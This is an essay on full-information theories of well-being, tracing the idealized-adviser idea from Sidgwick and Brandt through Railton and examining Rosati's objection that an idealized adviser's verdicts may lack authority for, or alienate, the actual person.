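# Alienation and personal identity between a person and their idealized adviser

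## How a person's good came to be defined by a better-informed self, 1874 to 1986

Full-information accounts hold that a person's good is what she would want for herself if she were fully and vividly informed and made no errors in reasoning. Her good here means her well-being, or how well her life goes for her, whatever its moral worth. Some philosophers in this debate call this non-moral good. Since nobody is that well informed, the theories rely on a hypothetical, improved version of each person. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, this idealized adviser considers the actual person as she is now, and the person's good is what the adviser would want her to want.

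Idealization turns the actual person into the adviser by giving her more knowledge, a stronger imagination, and better reasoning. These changes could leave the adviser with a very different outlook, and Rosati (1995) objected in *Full Information Accounts of the Good* that the verdicts of someone so changed may have no authority for the actual person. A verdict has authority if it gives her a reason and engages her if it moves her, and it can do either without the other. Alienation occurs when a supposed good, or the adviser who names it, doesn't connect with anything she recognizes or could recognize as hers. The same worry arises about AI systems that speak to a user as an improved version of that user.

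### Wanting things out of ignorance

On the simplest theory of this kind, a thing is good for a person just because she wants it. Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, traced the idea to Thomas Hobbes, who held that each man calls good whatever he desires. Sidgwick limited the question to what a man desires for its own sake and for himself, but he noted that people still often want what they know is bad for them on the whole, such as champagne that is sure to disagree with them, or revenge when it is in their interest to make peace.

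Desires go wrong more plainly when they rest on ignorance. In a post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author describe someone who wants to drink from a glass because she thinks it contains water, when it contains bleach. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, describes someone who wants to see a man hanged but loses the desire on learning that the man is the defense attorney, not the accused. He also describes a philosopher who is tempted to become a lifeguard, but less so after hearing that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. Loeb observes that in each case the later desire seems to be an improvement on the earlier one, and the fuller information seems responsible for the improvement.

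Two considerations kept many philosophers from giving up on desire and concluding that bleach is bad for people whatever anybody wants. The first is the long record of failed attempts to say what goodness is independently of desire, which Shemmer (2011) points to in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*. The second is the conviction that a person's good must engage her. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition behind desire-based theories as the thought that the ends by which we judge the success of a life should not be completely alien to the ends of the person living it. Full-information accounts are meant to keep that connection while respecting Loeb's observation that informed wants improve on uninformed ones. They define a person's good by what she herself would want if she knew better.

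### Sidgwick, Rawls and Brandt

Sidgwick considered defining a person's future good as what she would now desire if she accurately foresaw all the consequences of all the courses of action open to her. This definition relies on the desires she would have rather than the ones she has. It also makes her compare everything she could do, so a want no longer counts merely because she has overlooked an alternative. crazy88 and the co-author trace the idea to 1874, when the first edition of *Methods of Ethics* appeared. The wording may be later, because in a preface reprinted in the 1907 edition, Sidgwick reports making so many changes for the second edition that he published them separately for owners of the first.

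John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), applied the test to whole plans of life, since a career or a marriage makes sense only as part of a plan. As crazy88 and the co-author quote him, a person's good is the plan she would choose after careful reflection in which, knowing all the relevant facts, she considered "what it would be like to carry out these plans". Rawls thus also required her to know what a life would be like to lead, as well as what its consequences would be.

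Having the relevant fact might still not be enough, since the champagne drinker has it and wants the glass anyway. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a procedure called cognitive psychotherapy, which works on desires directly. The person brings the relevant information to mind repeatedly and vividly, at the times when it matters, and the desires that survive count as rational. Brandt took "good" to mean, roughly, what a person would desire after this treatment. Velleman's *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) retells Brandt's example of a Harvard professor weighing an offer from Los Angeles. Brandt advised the professor to ask whether he would prefer the new post after cognitive psychotherapy, and held that the answer would settle what to choose. This made the test psychological, because whether a desire survives is a matter of cause and effect, and a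 person can lose a desire without finding an argument against it.

John Harsanyi (1982) also required a state of mind conducive to rational choice. Shemmer explains why the list of requirements kept growing. Suppose someone has to choose between two films. Facts about the films are not enough if she cannot take them in. Even if she thinks quickly, she may not know how each film would affect her, and perhaps only someone who has seen both can know that. An account that follows this reasoning to its conclusion requires the informed self to have experienced every life open to the actual person and to reason faultlessly from ends to means.

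Each of these additions fills a gap but also takes the informed self further from the person whose good is in question. Shemmer gives the example of an uneducated laborer whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving complicated theorems. That self's wish to work on a hard problem has little to do with what makes a good life for the laborer.

### Railton's adviser

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, changed the question put to the informed self. He imagines giving an actual individual, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with full information about his own body and mind, his history, his circumstances and the relevant laws of nature. He calls the resulting person A+. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition, rather than what A+ wants for himself. Whatever satisfies an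 interest of that kind is non-morally good for A. Railton's rough version is that a person's good is "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk, unaware that he is dehydrated. His better-informed self, Lonnie-Plus, knows that he is dehydrated, that milk would make things worse, that clear liquids would help, and how little Lonnie would enjoy drinking them. So Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, and clear liquids are good for Lonnie.

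Railton holds that facts about Lonnie's constitution and surroundings determine what is good for him, and that his adviser's wants respond to those facts. He compares the adviser to a physicist who knows everything relevant about a sample of uranium and assigns a probability of one fifth to a certain rate of decay. She assigns that probability because it is correct; her judgment does not make it correct. The comparison might suggest that objections to the adviser are only objections to a way of measuring a person's good. Railton also hopes for a general theory of how desires vary with beliefs, which would remove any essential reference to A+, the imagined, idealized version of a person A. But that theory would still have to describe what A's desires would become under idealization, and whether those desires have a claim on A is the point in dispute.

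It is fairly clear what Lonnie would want if he learned one fact about milk, and Railton suggests reaching A+ by a long series of such small corrections. This works only if the order in which A learns things makes no difference in the end, which Railton admits is "a big 'if'". A person who reads about war before she falls in love may end up with different desires from someone who falls in love first.

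### Why the adviser wants things for someone else

Railton's indirect question avoids a mistake called the conditional fallacy, which is to explain a fact about a person by what would be true of her under some condition, when meeting that condition would change the fact. crazy88 and the co-author give an everyday case. It may be good for someone who wants to see a film to look up when it starts. Her fully informed self already knows the time, so she has no wish to look it up. If the actual person's good were whatever her informed self wanted for herself, it would not include finding out the time. Railton's own case is more general. A+ wants no further information, since there is none to be had, but he may well want A to have more.

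The same trouble occurs in theories of reasons for action. In *Ideal Self In Non-Ideal Circumstances*, Sušnik (2017) discusses a bad reasoner who plainly has a reason to take a course in logic, though an ideally rational version of him would see no point in it. Sušnik also recounts a case that Michael Smith took from Gary Watson, in which a squash player who cannot bear losing feels a strong urge to hit his opponent with the racket. If he were calm and clearheaded, he would walk over and shake hands. As he is, he had better keep away from his opponent until he has cooled down.

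Smith's names for the two ways of using an ideal self have become standard. On the example model, the actual person should do what her ideal self would do in her place. On the advice model, she should do what her ideal self would advise her to do, given that she is not ideal. The squash player should therefore go over to his opponent on the example model but stay away on the advice model. Shemmer classes Railton's theory as an advice model, although Railton's talk of A+ stepping "into A's shoes" sounds at first like the example model. An A+ who fully took Lonnie's place would share his ignorance and want the milk, so Railton must mean that A+ keeps his own knowledge while he judges what he would want to want in Lonnie's place.

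The advice model needs an adviser who means well. Shemmer points out that a man may want his neighbor to clean their common path more often without this being any good for the neighbor. Likewise, a fully informed self who wanted leisure for herself and hard labor for the actual person would show only that she was perverse. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would exclude such advisers but make the definition circular, because to be benevolent is to aim at someone's well-being, which the theory was supposed to define. Sušnik raises a different worry, about identity. If all that matters is good advice, any ideally placed adviser would do, and it is unclear why the adviser has to be an improved version of the person advised. The natural answer is that only the person's own improved self would start from her concerns, which is convincing to the extent that those concerns survive the idealization.

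### An "intolerably alienated" conception

Railton accepted that a person's good must engage him, and critics have quoted his wording ever since. In *Facts and Values*, his other essay of 1986, he wrote that anything intrinsically valuable for a person must be connected with something he would find "in some degree compelling or attractive", "at least if he were rational ...". To suppose that someone's good might fail to engage him in any such way would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, treats the remark as a test for every theory of well-being, including those based on pleasure or on a list of objective goods. His example is Ann, whose job is tedious and meaningless to her, whose family is manipulative, and whose religion only shames her. To insist that these things are nevertheless intrinsically good for Ann would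 alienate her from her own good. Philosophers widely agree that Railton said something true here, though Fanciullo finds little agreement on what it was.

Railton's own theory has to pass this test too, and how hard the test is depends on the clause "at least if he were rational and aware". Sušnik reports a case from Robert Johnson that shows why some such clause is necessary. A man wakes up convinced that he is James Bond. A doctor would be good for him, but he cannot see that, so the test should not require a person's good to attract him in whatever state he happens to be in. But if "rational and aware" means as rational and aware as A+, Railton's theory passes too easily. A+ wants A to have the thing by definition, and it doesn't follow that A could ever care for it. If the clause instead describes a state that A himself could reach, the definition alone does not guarantee that A's good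 will pass.

An invented case illustrates the difference. Nora is blunt and feels little for other people. She must choose between a demanding career and several years of caring for a relative, and she wants the career. Suppose first a situation like Lonnie's but with higher stakes, in which the job would ruin her health and she does not know it. Her adviser would warn her against it, and she would easily see why, because she already cares about her health.

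Now suppose that the adviser has no such news. She has imagined both lives vividly and completely, including what the relative would go through, which has left her with a tenderness that Nora lacks. On the example model, the adviser would choose the years of care, and Nora should do the same. On the advice model, the adviser also considers that Nora would be bored and short-tempered at the bedside, and may therefore prefer the career for her. But Railton includes a person's ability to acquire new tastes among the facts the adviser considers, so the adviser may instead want Nora to become someone who wants to give the care. Nora could accept everything the adviser knows and still find nothing attractive in the proposal.

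Railton has two replies to a case like this. He expects that a person who became vividly convinced that full reflection did not support her desire would feel that this counted against acting on it. He grants that neither reason nor logic may require the change and that it may be "merely psychological", but this is no problem for a theory that starts from psychological facts. Nora's engagement therefore depends on her having the usual respect for her own better-informed opinion. His other reply is that wants tend to move toward interests through trial and error. In the essay as reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (Railton 2003), Lonnie happens to buy a bottle of 7-Up, feels better, and over several trips comes to want clear drinks when he is ill. Railton adds that the process is unreliable and that people often live out normal lives without recognizing some of their most fundamental interests.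 It also works best where the results are quick and bodily, unlike those of several years of care.

The dispute continues in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang 2025), which imagines David, who is alone and miserable abroad and does not know about a music festival near his apartment. Full information might turn David into a music lover who would want the actual David to go. Zhuang argues that if the actual David has no feeling for music, the music lover's wants give him no reason to go. Railton could answer that a competent adviser would expect David to be bored and recommend something else. This answer works if David would be bored, but it does not cover the case where he could learn to love music and does not currently want to.

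Railton noticed that idealization might interfere with what it was meant to reveal. In a footnote to *Moral Realism*, he concedes that A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside his present desires when he considers what he would want in A's place, and that giving a person the knowledge needed to measure his interests may "perturb his psychology". He regards this as a measurement problem, like those that affect surveys of people's ordinary preferences, and calls for a theory to correct for it. In Nora's case, the correction would have to separate the tenderness her adviser acquired through idealization from what the adviser learned about Nora's interests, and Railton gives no procedure for doing so.

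## Rosati's objection of 1995 that the adviser's verdicts lack authority

Railton suspected that idealizing a person might disturb the psychology he hoped to learn about, and he left the problem to a better theory of measurement. Rosati (1995) sees this disturbance as a threat to the adviser's authority. Her paper, *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, begins with choices that would make someone into different people: a secular or religious life, a life in the arts or in business, a life that develops her intellect or one that develops her empathy. What the person loved and hated would depend on which life she chose. An adviser who compares these lives for her has to appreciate all of them, and Rosati argues that this can leave the adviser with wants that have no authority for the actual person.

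### The argument in six steps

Norlin (1995), who reviewed the article in March of that year, and Shemmer, who quotes from it, give enough of the argument to set out its steps:

1. Something can be good for a person only if it connects with what she cares about.
2. On a full-information account, her good is what her idealized adviser would want her to want, and this adviser fully appreciates every life open to her, in imagination as well as intellect.
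3. Appreciating some of those lives takes emotional capacities, such as empathy, that the actual person may lack. Idealization then has to supply them.
4. The new capacities change the traits that shape what the adviser wants, including what she wants for the actual person.
5. The actual person may not have those traits, may not want them, and may not endorse them.
6. In that case, the bare fact that the adviser wants something for her need not matter to her, so this fact cannot be what makes the thing good for her.

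Rosati also argues that the idea of the adviser is incoherent, because no one could appreciate all the lives open to a person from a single standpoint.

Norlin illustrates the first argument with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults and failures. To grasp how uncomfortable she makes them, her adviser has to empathize with them, and an adviser that empathetic will presumably want her to be gentler. If the woman has no empathy, the adviser's wish may not move her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and has no need to order black bottom pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed self wants her to.

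The theory has a good motive for step 3. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defends giving the adviser experience as well as facts, because her desires should respond to what the options would really be like. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it and still love it when she tries it. Sobel likens idealization to a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best, in which the testers cleanse her palate between flavors and vary the order. These precautions don't change the taster's palate, but the argument is about cases where idealizing the adviser does something like giving her a new one, as when she has to learn empathy before she can appreciate an option.

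A defender of Railton could say that the pie is a poor comparison. Empathy is more like good eyesight than like a taste, because it reveals that the friends are hurt, while an obsession with chocolate reveals nothing about the pie that the chocolate-hater has missed. But the woman can learn that her friends are hurt if she is willing to believe them when they say so. She would then know it and still not mind, whereas the adviser has the wish because she minds that they are hurt.

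Step 4 is therefore easier to attack than step 3. A skilled swindler reads his victim's hopes and fears accurately without sharing or respecting them. If an adviser could read people that well while staying as indifferent as the actual person, idealization would add to her knowledge without changing her wants much. But this reply creates a problem for full-information theorists. Brandt wanted the facts brought vividly to mind because vividness changes desires, and Rawls wanted the person to consider what it would be like to carry out a plan. An adviser who registers every feeling as a swindler does may not know what it is like to live a life of sympathy.

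### Nora and her tender adviser

Each step applies to Nora, the blunt woman who has to choose between a demanding career and several years of caring for a relative. Her adviser became tender by imagining those years vividly, and because of that tenderness, the adviser wants Nora to want to give the care.

Suppose Nora thinks being tender would make her worse at her work, so she doesn't want to be tender, and she also sees no merit in it. She can believe that the adviser knows more than she does and still learn from the adviser's wish only what a woman with a different temperament wants.

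The argument fails if Nora has long wished she were kinder. She would then aspire to the adviser's tenderness, and the verdict would connect with a concern she has now. So the adviser does not lose authority merely because Nora lacks the trait. The argument also does not affect the adviser's warning in the other version of the case, where the job would ruin Nora's health, because that warning does not depend on tenderness.

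According to Shemmer, Rosati allowed that a person might protest that the fully informed self is "not really her", but thought that the adviser need not be the same person in the ordinary sense. The adviser's reactions can have authority as long as her standpoint addresses the worries that made the person look for a better-informed view. Shemmer takes this as a sign that Rosati was unsure how strong her argument was. By Rosati's test, if Nora consulted an adviser because she was afraid of overlooking something about the job, the news about her health is relevant to that concern. The adviser's wish that Nora were tender is relevant only if Nora had also wondered what sort of person to be.

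According to Shemmer, Rosati also worries that full information may change a personality so much that nobody can be sure it has not introduced repugnant traits. Before relying on her adviser, Nora would have to be satisfied with the adviser's character, which she could judge only from her current outlook.

Murphy (1999) compares Rosati's objection with an older one to Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing who they would be in it, and critics such as Ronald Dworkin questioned whether the decisions of imaginary contractors bind actual people. The comparison is only partly helpful, because one problem with an imaginary contract is that nobody agreed to it, and advice needs no prior agreement. A doctor can give a patient a reason to stop smoking without the patient's consent, because the patient cares about staying alive. On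 Rosati's argument, Nora's adviser lacks a link to something Nora cares about, and Nora would not create one just by agreeing in advance to listen to her.

### Reasons, motives and goodwill

The adviser's verdict can have authority even when Nora shrugs at it. Suppose the warning about her health reaches her after a week without sleep, and she cannot bring herself to care. She still has a reason to refuse the job, and she would probably care about it after a night's rest. If Nora is easily impressed, a message supposedly from an improved Nora might also move her immediately, even if a practical joker had written it and it gave her no reason to do anything.

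Shemmer gives an example in which a person has no reason to do what his idealized adviser wants. A man's fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion that is consistent with his information but not required by it, and then wants the actual man to convert too. Shemmer holds that it would be unreasonable for the actual man to do so, even after hearing what his informed self wants. The conversion resulted from the informed self's experiences, and nothing in those experiences supports it by the actual man's standards.

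Shemmer applies the same reasoning to ice cream. Someone has only ever eaten chocolate, and her informed self tries vanilla and prefers it. Shemmer argues that the taste caused the preference but justifies it only if vanilla serves something that the actual person already wants or should want. This standard seems too severe, since most people would take the news that they would prefer vanilla as a reason to try some. Shemmer answers that they are relying on a standing desire for pleasure, and that a desire-based theory cannot assume pleasure because it was meant to explain what pleasure is. This is hard to accept as an account of what people have reason to eat. The conversion is the more persuasive example, because following the informed self would go against the man's current convictions. Nora's case lies between the two, because her adviser's tenderness responds to something real in the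 relative's life, much as the preference for vanilla responds to a real taste, but conflicts with Nora's view of how to live.

An adviser can also fail the person by not caring about her. In another of Shemmer's cases, a gay man's informed self tries a relationship with a woman and comes to feel disgust at his counterpart's desires. The informed self doesn't want the actual man to marry a woman, since he knows it would do the man no good as he is, but he wants him to start changing his desires because he cannot stand the thought of them. If the actual man were already ashamed of himself, the verdict might move him a great deal, but it still would not be advice given for his sake.

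### An adviser who thinks the person better off dead

An adviser can fail to value a person's life properly without feeling any hostility toward her. Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the whole approach is unworkable, and *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post by crazy88 and a co-author, recounts his objections. In one of them, an adviser who has known life at a level the actual person will never reach may judge her so limited that she would be better off dead.

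Sobel objects to how the adviser reaches this judgment. The post compares her to someone contemplating her own life after an accident that has caused severe mental damage. Such a person may be unable to judge that life objectively because it is so much harder than the one before. Similarly, the adviser compares the actual person's life with her own instead of judging how good it is for the person living it. crazy88 and the co-author add that recommending death is not always wrong, since death may sometimes be best for a person. The objection is to an adviser who recommends it because she has become biased against ordinary lives.

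Such an adviser may act out of pity. Requiring her to be benevolent would therefore not exclude her, even if one could state the requirement without the circularity that Shemmer identified. She wishes the actual person well but has lost the ability to see what makes an ordinary life worth living. Murphy quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations which full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value", which helps explain this loss. A person may treasure an evening with friends partly because her time and her circle of acquaintances are limited, and an adviser who has experienced every possible evening may no longer understand why.

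Railton's definition might seem to solve this problem. *In Defense of Naturalism* (2016), a student paper written in 2011 about Rosati's other 1995 article, quotes her version of the definition, in which the adviser considers the actual person's position "as someone about to assume her position". An adviser who is about to live the life she recommends has a selfish motive to recommend a good one, so she needs no benevolence and the circularity disappears. She also won't want leisure for herself and hard labor for the actual person, because the labor would soon be hers.

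This works less well for the gay man. His adviser would dread taking his place, and might want the desires that disgust him changed even more urgently. It doesn't help Nora either. If her adviser is about to become Nora, the adviser will lose her own tenderness, and since she values it, she may want Nora to develop some so that she can regain it. A reader who commented on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* similarly suspected that advisers might argue for whatever life would make the person resemble them.

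In Sobel's case, the remedy may even strengthen the bias. An adviser about to take an ordinary person's place is like someone who has just learned that she will suffer the brain injury tomorrow. She would lose most of what she values, and may prefer death for that reason, while the actual person has lost nothing. Knowing that she won't miss her old life once she has forgotten it would reassure an adviser who cares only about how the new life will feel from inside. But people can dread dementia while believing that they won't mind it when it comes, and the adviser may feel the same way. If she forgot her old life before giving her advice, she would lose the knowledge that qualified her to give it.

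One commenter on the post suspects that the adviser's judgment comes from the human tendency to feel losses about two to two and a half times as strongly as equal gains. The commenter argues that this tendency can lead people into inconsistent preferences, so a sound idealization would already have taught the adviser to evaluate outcomes without regard to how far they are from her own position. This would remove her dread of falling from that position, but she might still not see the worth of an ordinary life if she has lost the ability to value it.

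Another commenter thinks the obvious advice would be to raise the actual person to the adviser's level. That advice leaves Sobel's question unanswered if she can't be raised to that level, and otherwise amounts to advising her to become someone else, or at least someone very different. She may not want that, just as Nora doesn't want to be tender.

### Which adviser to listen to

Rosati's other 1995 article, "Naturalism, Normativity, and the Open Question Argument", raises a difficulty about advisers who have not changed enough. To make an open question argument against a definition of "good" is to point out that people can sensibly wonder whether a thing is good even when it meets the definition. *In Defense of Naturalism* retells Rosati's example of Sally, who lives a cautious and strictly ordered life. She dislikes how much she likes order, admires her spontaneous friend Madelyn, and wonders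 whether to try therapy that would loosen her up.

Suppose Sally could consult two advisers who are both fully informed and reason faultlessly from ends to means. One shares her love of order and wants her to leave her habits alone, while the other has Madelyn's temperament and wants her to change. Sally can choose between them only by deciding what kind of person she wants to be, which is what she hoped to find out. Railton's definition favors the adviser with Sally's own starting point. Rosati replies that people are self-inventors who, through reflection, come to identify with some of their desires and reject others. Identifying Sally with her current traits would give them "a normative authority that they lack".

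The two articles pose a dilemma for Railton. If the adviser keeps Sally's traits, she isn't well placed to decide whether Sally should keep them. If the adviser acquires new traits, Sally can ask, as Nora does, why she should listen to someone with those traits.

Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, a thesis about Rosati's argument, replies that a person's ideals are already part of her motivational system. This answers the difficulty in Sally's case as first described. Her admiration for Madelyn and her dislike of her own habits are motives of hers, just as her love of order is. Her adviser begins with all of these motives, knows how the therapy would turn out, and can recommend it because Sally herself wants to change. The reply doesn't require a second adviser with Madelyn's temperament or reduce Sally to her habits.

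The reply is less effective if Sally also doubts her ideals. She might suspect that she admires spontaneity only because Madelyn is popular, and an adviser who starts from that admiration would then be starting from something Sally doubts. *In Defense of Naturalism* argues that such doubt has to stop somewhere, since someone who set aside all her desires at once would have nothing left to assess them by. This is plausible, and it limits how far anyone can invent herself. But it shows only that Sally has to rely on some of her motives whenever she reflects. It does not show which ones, or that they must be the same each time.

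The student paper proposes that certain desires, such as the desire for happiness, are safe from doubt because everyone has them. Advisers who shared that aim and knew everything would agree on how to achieve it. Rosati anticipated this, writing that people also care about "what sort of happy person to be". The paper replies that either one way of life would make Sally happiest or several would do equally well, and that Rosati herself accepts that a person's good may sometimes be indeterminate. This reply ranks Sally's possible lives by the amount of happiness in them, so the adviser only has to calculate. This may be a good theory of well-being, but under it the adviser's wants no longer determine what is good for Sally.

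Rosati also thought that becoming fully informed and rational might make an adviser cold and calculating, and that most people would then find little to recommend in her reactions. *In Defense of Naturalism* replies that people can take advice from someone they don't want to resemble. It gives the example of a computer that has every fact about feelings but no feelings, and argues that people would have no reason to reject its recommendations, especially if following them had always turned out for the best. The distinction between an adviser and a role model is fair, and Lonnie would be wise to take the clear liquids whatever he thought of Lonnie-Plus. But to know that the advice had turned out for the best, people would need a way to judge the results that didn't depend on what the adviser wanted, and a theory that defines a person's good by the adviser's wants cannot provide one.

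Nora's case is harder for Beaulieu than Sally's, because tenderness is not among Nora's ideals and her adviser acquired it through idealization. Beaulieu's other reply is that the changes in motivation that come with full information are beneficial. Many clearly are, such as losing a desire for bleach. But calling the adviser's tenderness beneficial requires a measure of benefit. If the measure is what is good for Nora, the reply assumes what the account was meant to define. If the measure is only that the adviser knows more than Nora does, the reply repeats what Nora has already accepted.

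### Norlin's two qualifications

Norlin accepts less of Rosati's case than this exchange might suggest. One of his reservations is that it is an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what their advisers wanted for them. He leaves that open, along with whether the chocolate-hater is a fair comparison. He is right that reflection alone can't settle how most people would react. Their reaction would probably also depend on how the adviser was described. People might well respect "you, with all the facts" and be wary of "someone like you, with feelings you don't have", although both descriptions fit Nora's adviser.

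Evidence of this kind would bear first on engagement. If it showed that most people care about their adviser's verdicts, it would support Railton's expectation that people usually respect their own better-informed opinion. But the definition covers every person's good, so this finding would not save it if even a few people, fully awake and thinking clearly, were like Nora. Widespread indifference alone would not show that the verdicts give no reasons, because people can be indifferent to reasons they have. The evidence would matter more to someone who accepts step 1 of Rosati's argument, which implies that an adviser's wish cannot make something good for a person if it could never engage her.

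Norlin also has a reservation about the scope of Rosati's objection. He sees full-information accounts as one branch of a larger family modeled on the standard account of color, on which a thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. Likewise, a thing is good for someone if it would look good to her when she was well informed. Rosati's objection applies when being well informed means knowing everything about one's options. Norlin suggests that Rosati might accept an account on which it meant knowing all that one is capable of knowing. She herself describes "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the information available to her. Norlin regards the choice between fuller and more limited information as largely a matter of detail.

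If Nora cannot feel what the relative feels, a modest adviser can't either, and so never acquires the tenderness that set the adviser apart from Nora. But whether this answers Nora's objection depends on what "capable" means. Nora might become tender after a year at the bedside. If that counts as something she is capable of, the modest adviser will be tender too, and Nora can raise the same objection as before. If "capable" covers only what Nora could take in as she is now, the adviser stays recognizable to her.

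Keeping the adviser that close to the person also creates a problem. If a village's well contains a poison that nobody there can detect, a villager who knows everything she is capable of knowing still wants the water, so on the modest account the water is good for her. Philosophers turned to informed desires to avoid this same conclusion about the glass of bleach.

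## Rosati's internalism requirement of 1996 and its critics

In "Internalism and the Good for a Person" (1996), Rosati proposed a requirement that sets no fixed limit on what an idealized adviser may learn or how much she may change, as long as the actual person, thinking clearly, would care about what the adviser wanted for her. This avoids two problems, which are that an adviser who knew only what a villager could find out would let her drink from a well she cannot tell is poisoned, and that one who fully appreciated every life open to her might develop feelings she doesn't share. Under Rosati's requirement, the adviser may know about the poison, because the villager cares a great deal about what she would want if she knew what was in the water.

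Rosati's requirement is a form of internalism about a person's good. On this view, something can be good for a person only if she is able, in some specified sense, to care about it. Railton's remark about an "intolerably alienated" conception of someone's good expresses the same idea. Sarch (2010), in *Internalism about a person's good*, finds wide support for the view. One supporter is Velleman, who restricts it to what is intrinsically good for a person, or good for its own sake. Sarch credits Rosati with the most comprehensive case for internalism but argues that nobody should believe the view.

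### What counts as being able to care

Simple internalism is the claim that a thing can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it. But people are capable of caring about almost anything if someone interferes with them enough. A hypnotist or brain surgeon might give Nora a longing to spend years at her relative's bedside, or equally a longing to polish his own shoes. Simple internalism doesn't imply that polishing shoes would be good for Nora, because it states only a necessary condition. However, its purpose was to exclude supposed goods that have no connection with her, and it excludes hardly any.

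Strict internalism holds that something can be good for a person only if she could care about it without changing markedly. This excludes concern produced by hypnosis, but it makes her good depend on her current state, which may be bad. Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, describes Miserable Maud, a religious ascetic who believes that pleasures come from the devil and arranges her life to avoid them. Maud sometimes feels pleasure in spite of herself, but her outlook would have to change dramatically before she wanted more of it. Strict internalism therefore seems to imply that a life with more pleasure could not be good for her. The result is worse for someone whose parents taught her that she deserves nothing. If she would have to change a great deal before she could care about decent treatment, strict internalism implies that it could not be good for her.

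Rosati's own proposal, two-tier internalism, lies between these. A thing can be good for a person only if, for some set of idealized conditions,

1. under those conditions, considering her actual situation as someone about to enter it, she would care about the thing for her actual self; and
2. under ordinary optimal conditions, she would care about what she would care about for her actual self when so idealized.

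The requirement lets the adviser want things that the actual person cannot yet appreciate, as simple internalism does. Like strict internalism, it also depends on what the actual person cares about, but she has to care only about the adviser's verdict, not yet about the thing itself. Hawkins explains that this link to the person's motives is indirect. In ordinary circumstances, the person may be unable to recognize that something is good for her. But if she cares about what her adviser would want, learning that the adviser wants it would give her some motivation to pursue it.

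### Ordinary optimal conditions

Rosati uses "ordinary optimal conditions" to mean the best normally attainable conditions for thinking about one's good. The person is awake, calm and rational, and she isn't overlooking any readily available facts. Being drunk, deluded, hypnotized or clinically depressed would disqualify her. The conditions don't require expert knowledge or an unusual imagination, so the actual Nora can sometimes meet them.

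Rosati thinks this requirement does not lead to a regress. The worry is that if the adviser's verdicts count only when Nora cares about them under ordinary optimal conditions, perhaps her reactions under those conditions count only when she cares about them under some further conditions, and so on. Rosati's answer is that ordinary optimal conditions are the ones in which people already raise and try to settle questions about which conditions to trust. If Nora wonders whether to trust what she thinks when she is calm and awake, she should be calm and awake while she considers the question. She could consult an idealized adviser about it, but she was trying to decide what standing such advisers have.

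This explains why a person's questions stop where they do. It doesn't guarantee that her answers will be good, and requiring calm may sometimes make them worse. People often discover how much they love someone when they are frightened of losing him. If Nora feels tenderness only when she is distressed, ordinary optimal conditions exclude the moments in which she best understands what the years of care would mean to her. A defender of Rosati could say that Nora should remember those moments later and consider them calmly. That seems right, but her memory of the feeling may be much weaker than the feeling was.

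How many people meet the standard also depends on how one reads it. Hawkins describes ordinary optimal conditions as those that most people occupy most of the time. Rosati's phrase seems more demanding, because few people spend most of the day thinking calmly with every readily available fact in mind. On the demanding reading, someone who trusts a bad source of advice is more likely not to have been thinking well enough for her reaction to matter.

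### Three ways of idealizing Nora

One kind of idealization adds only facts. In the case where the job would ruin Nora's health without her knowing it, the adviser wants her to refuse it. Nora, rested and thinking clearly, cares about what she would want if she had the facts, since she consulted an adviser because she feared she was missing something. Both conditions hold, so refusing the job can be good for her. In the other case, where there is no news about her health, an adviser who learned the facts and kept Nora's temperament would still prefer the career. This idealization therefore doesn't support the claim that the years of care would be good for her.

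If idealization also adds empathy, the adviser gains the tenderness that Nora lacks and wants her to want to give the care. The condition on the adviser now holds, but the condition on Nora fails because she doesn't care what a tender version of herself would want. The condition on Nora would hold if she had long wished to be kinder. Two-tier internalism therefore makes precise how a person's aspirations affect the adviser's authority.

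Under hypnosis, Nora would want the years of care for herself, which is enough to satisfy simple internalism. Two-tier internalism adds a condition on the actual person, and it excludes that desire because Nora, when awake and calm, doesn't care what a hypnotist could make her want.

But suppose Nora has followed a hypnotist for years and believes that people want the right things only when he has put them in a trance. She is awake and not in distress, and she cares very much about what she would want in the trance. Whether those desires pass the test depends on what "rational" means. If it means only that her beliefs are consistent and that she reasons well from ends to means, they pass. If it also means that she trusts the right people, Rosati can exclude the desires, but only by using a standard of good judgment that doesn't come from anything Nora cares about.

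A further question is what exactly Nora has to care about. She might sincerely say that she cares what she would want if she felt her relative's distress, then lose interest when she hears the answer. If a general respect for that kind of adviser is enough, the adviser can want a life for Nora that doesn't appeal to her, which was the complaint against Railton. If she has to care about each particular verdict, she can dismiss any advice that surprises her, even though a good adviser will sometimes surprise her. The best reading is probably that each verdict has to count for something with her while she is thinking clearly, even if she acts against it. Railton expected people to respond to their own better-informed opinion in this way, while Rosati makes this response a condition that an idealization can fail to meet.

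### Five arguments for internalism

Rosati offered five arguments that some form of internalism is true. Sarch argues that none succeeds, although he grants that she has good reasons for thinking that two-tier internalism is the best way to formulate the intuition behind internalism. Some of the arguments would establish at most the simple internalism that she rejected.

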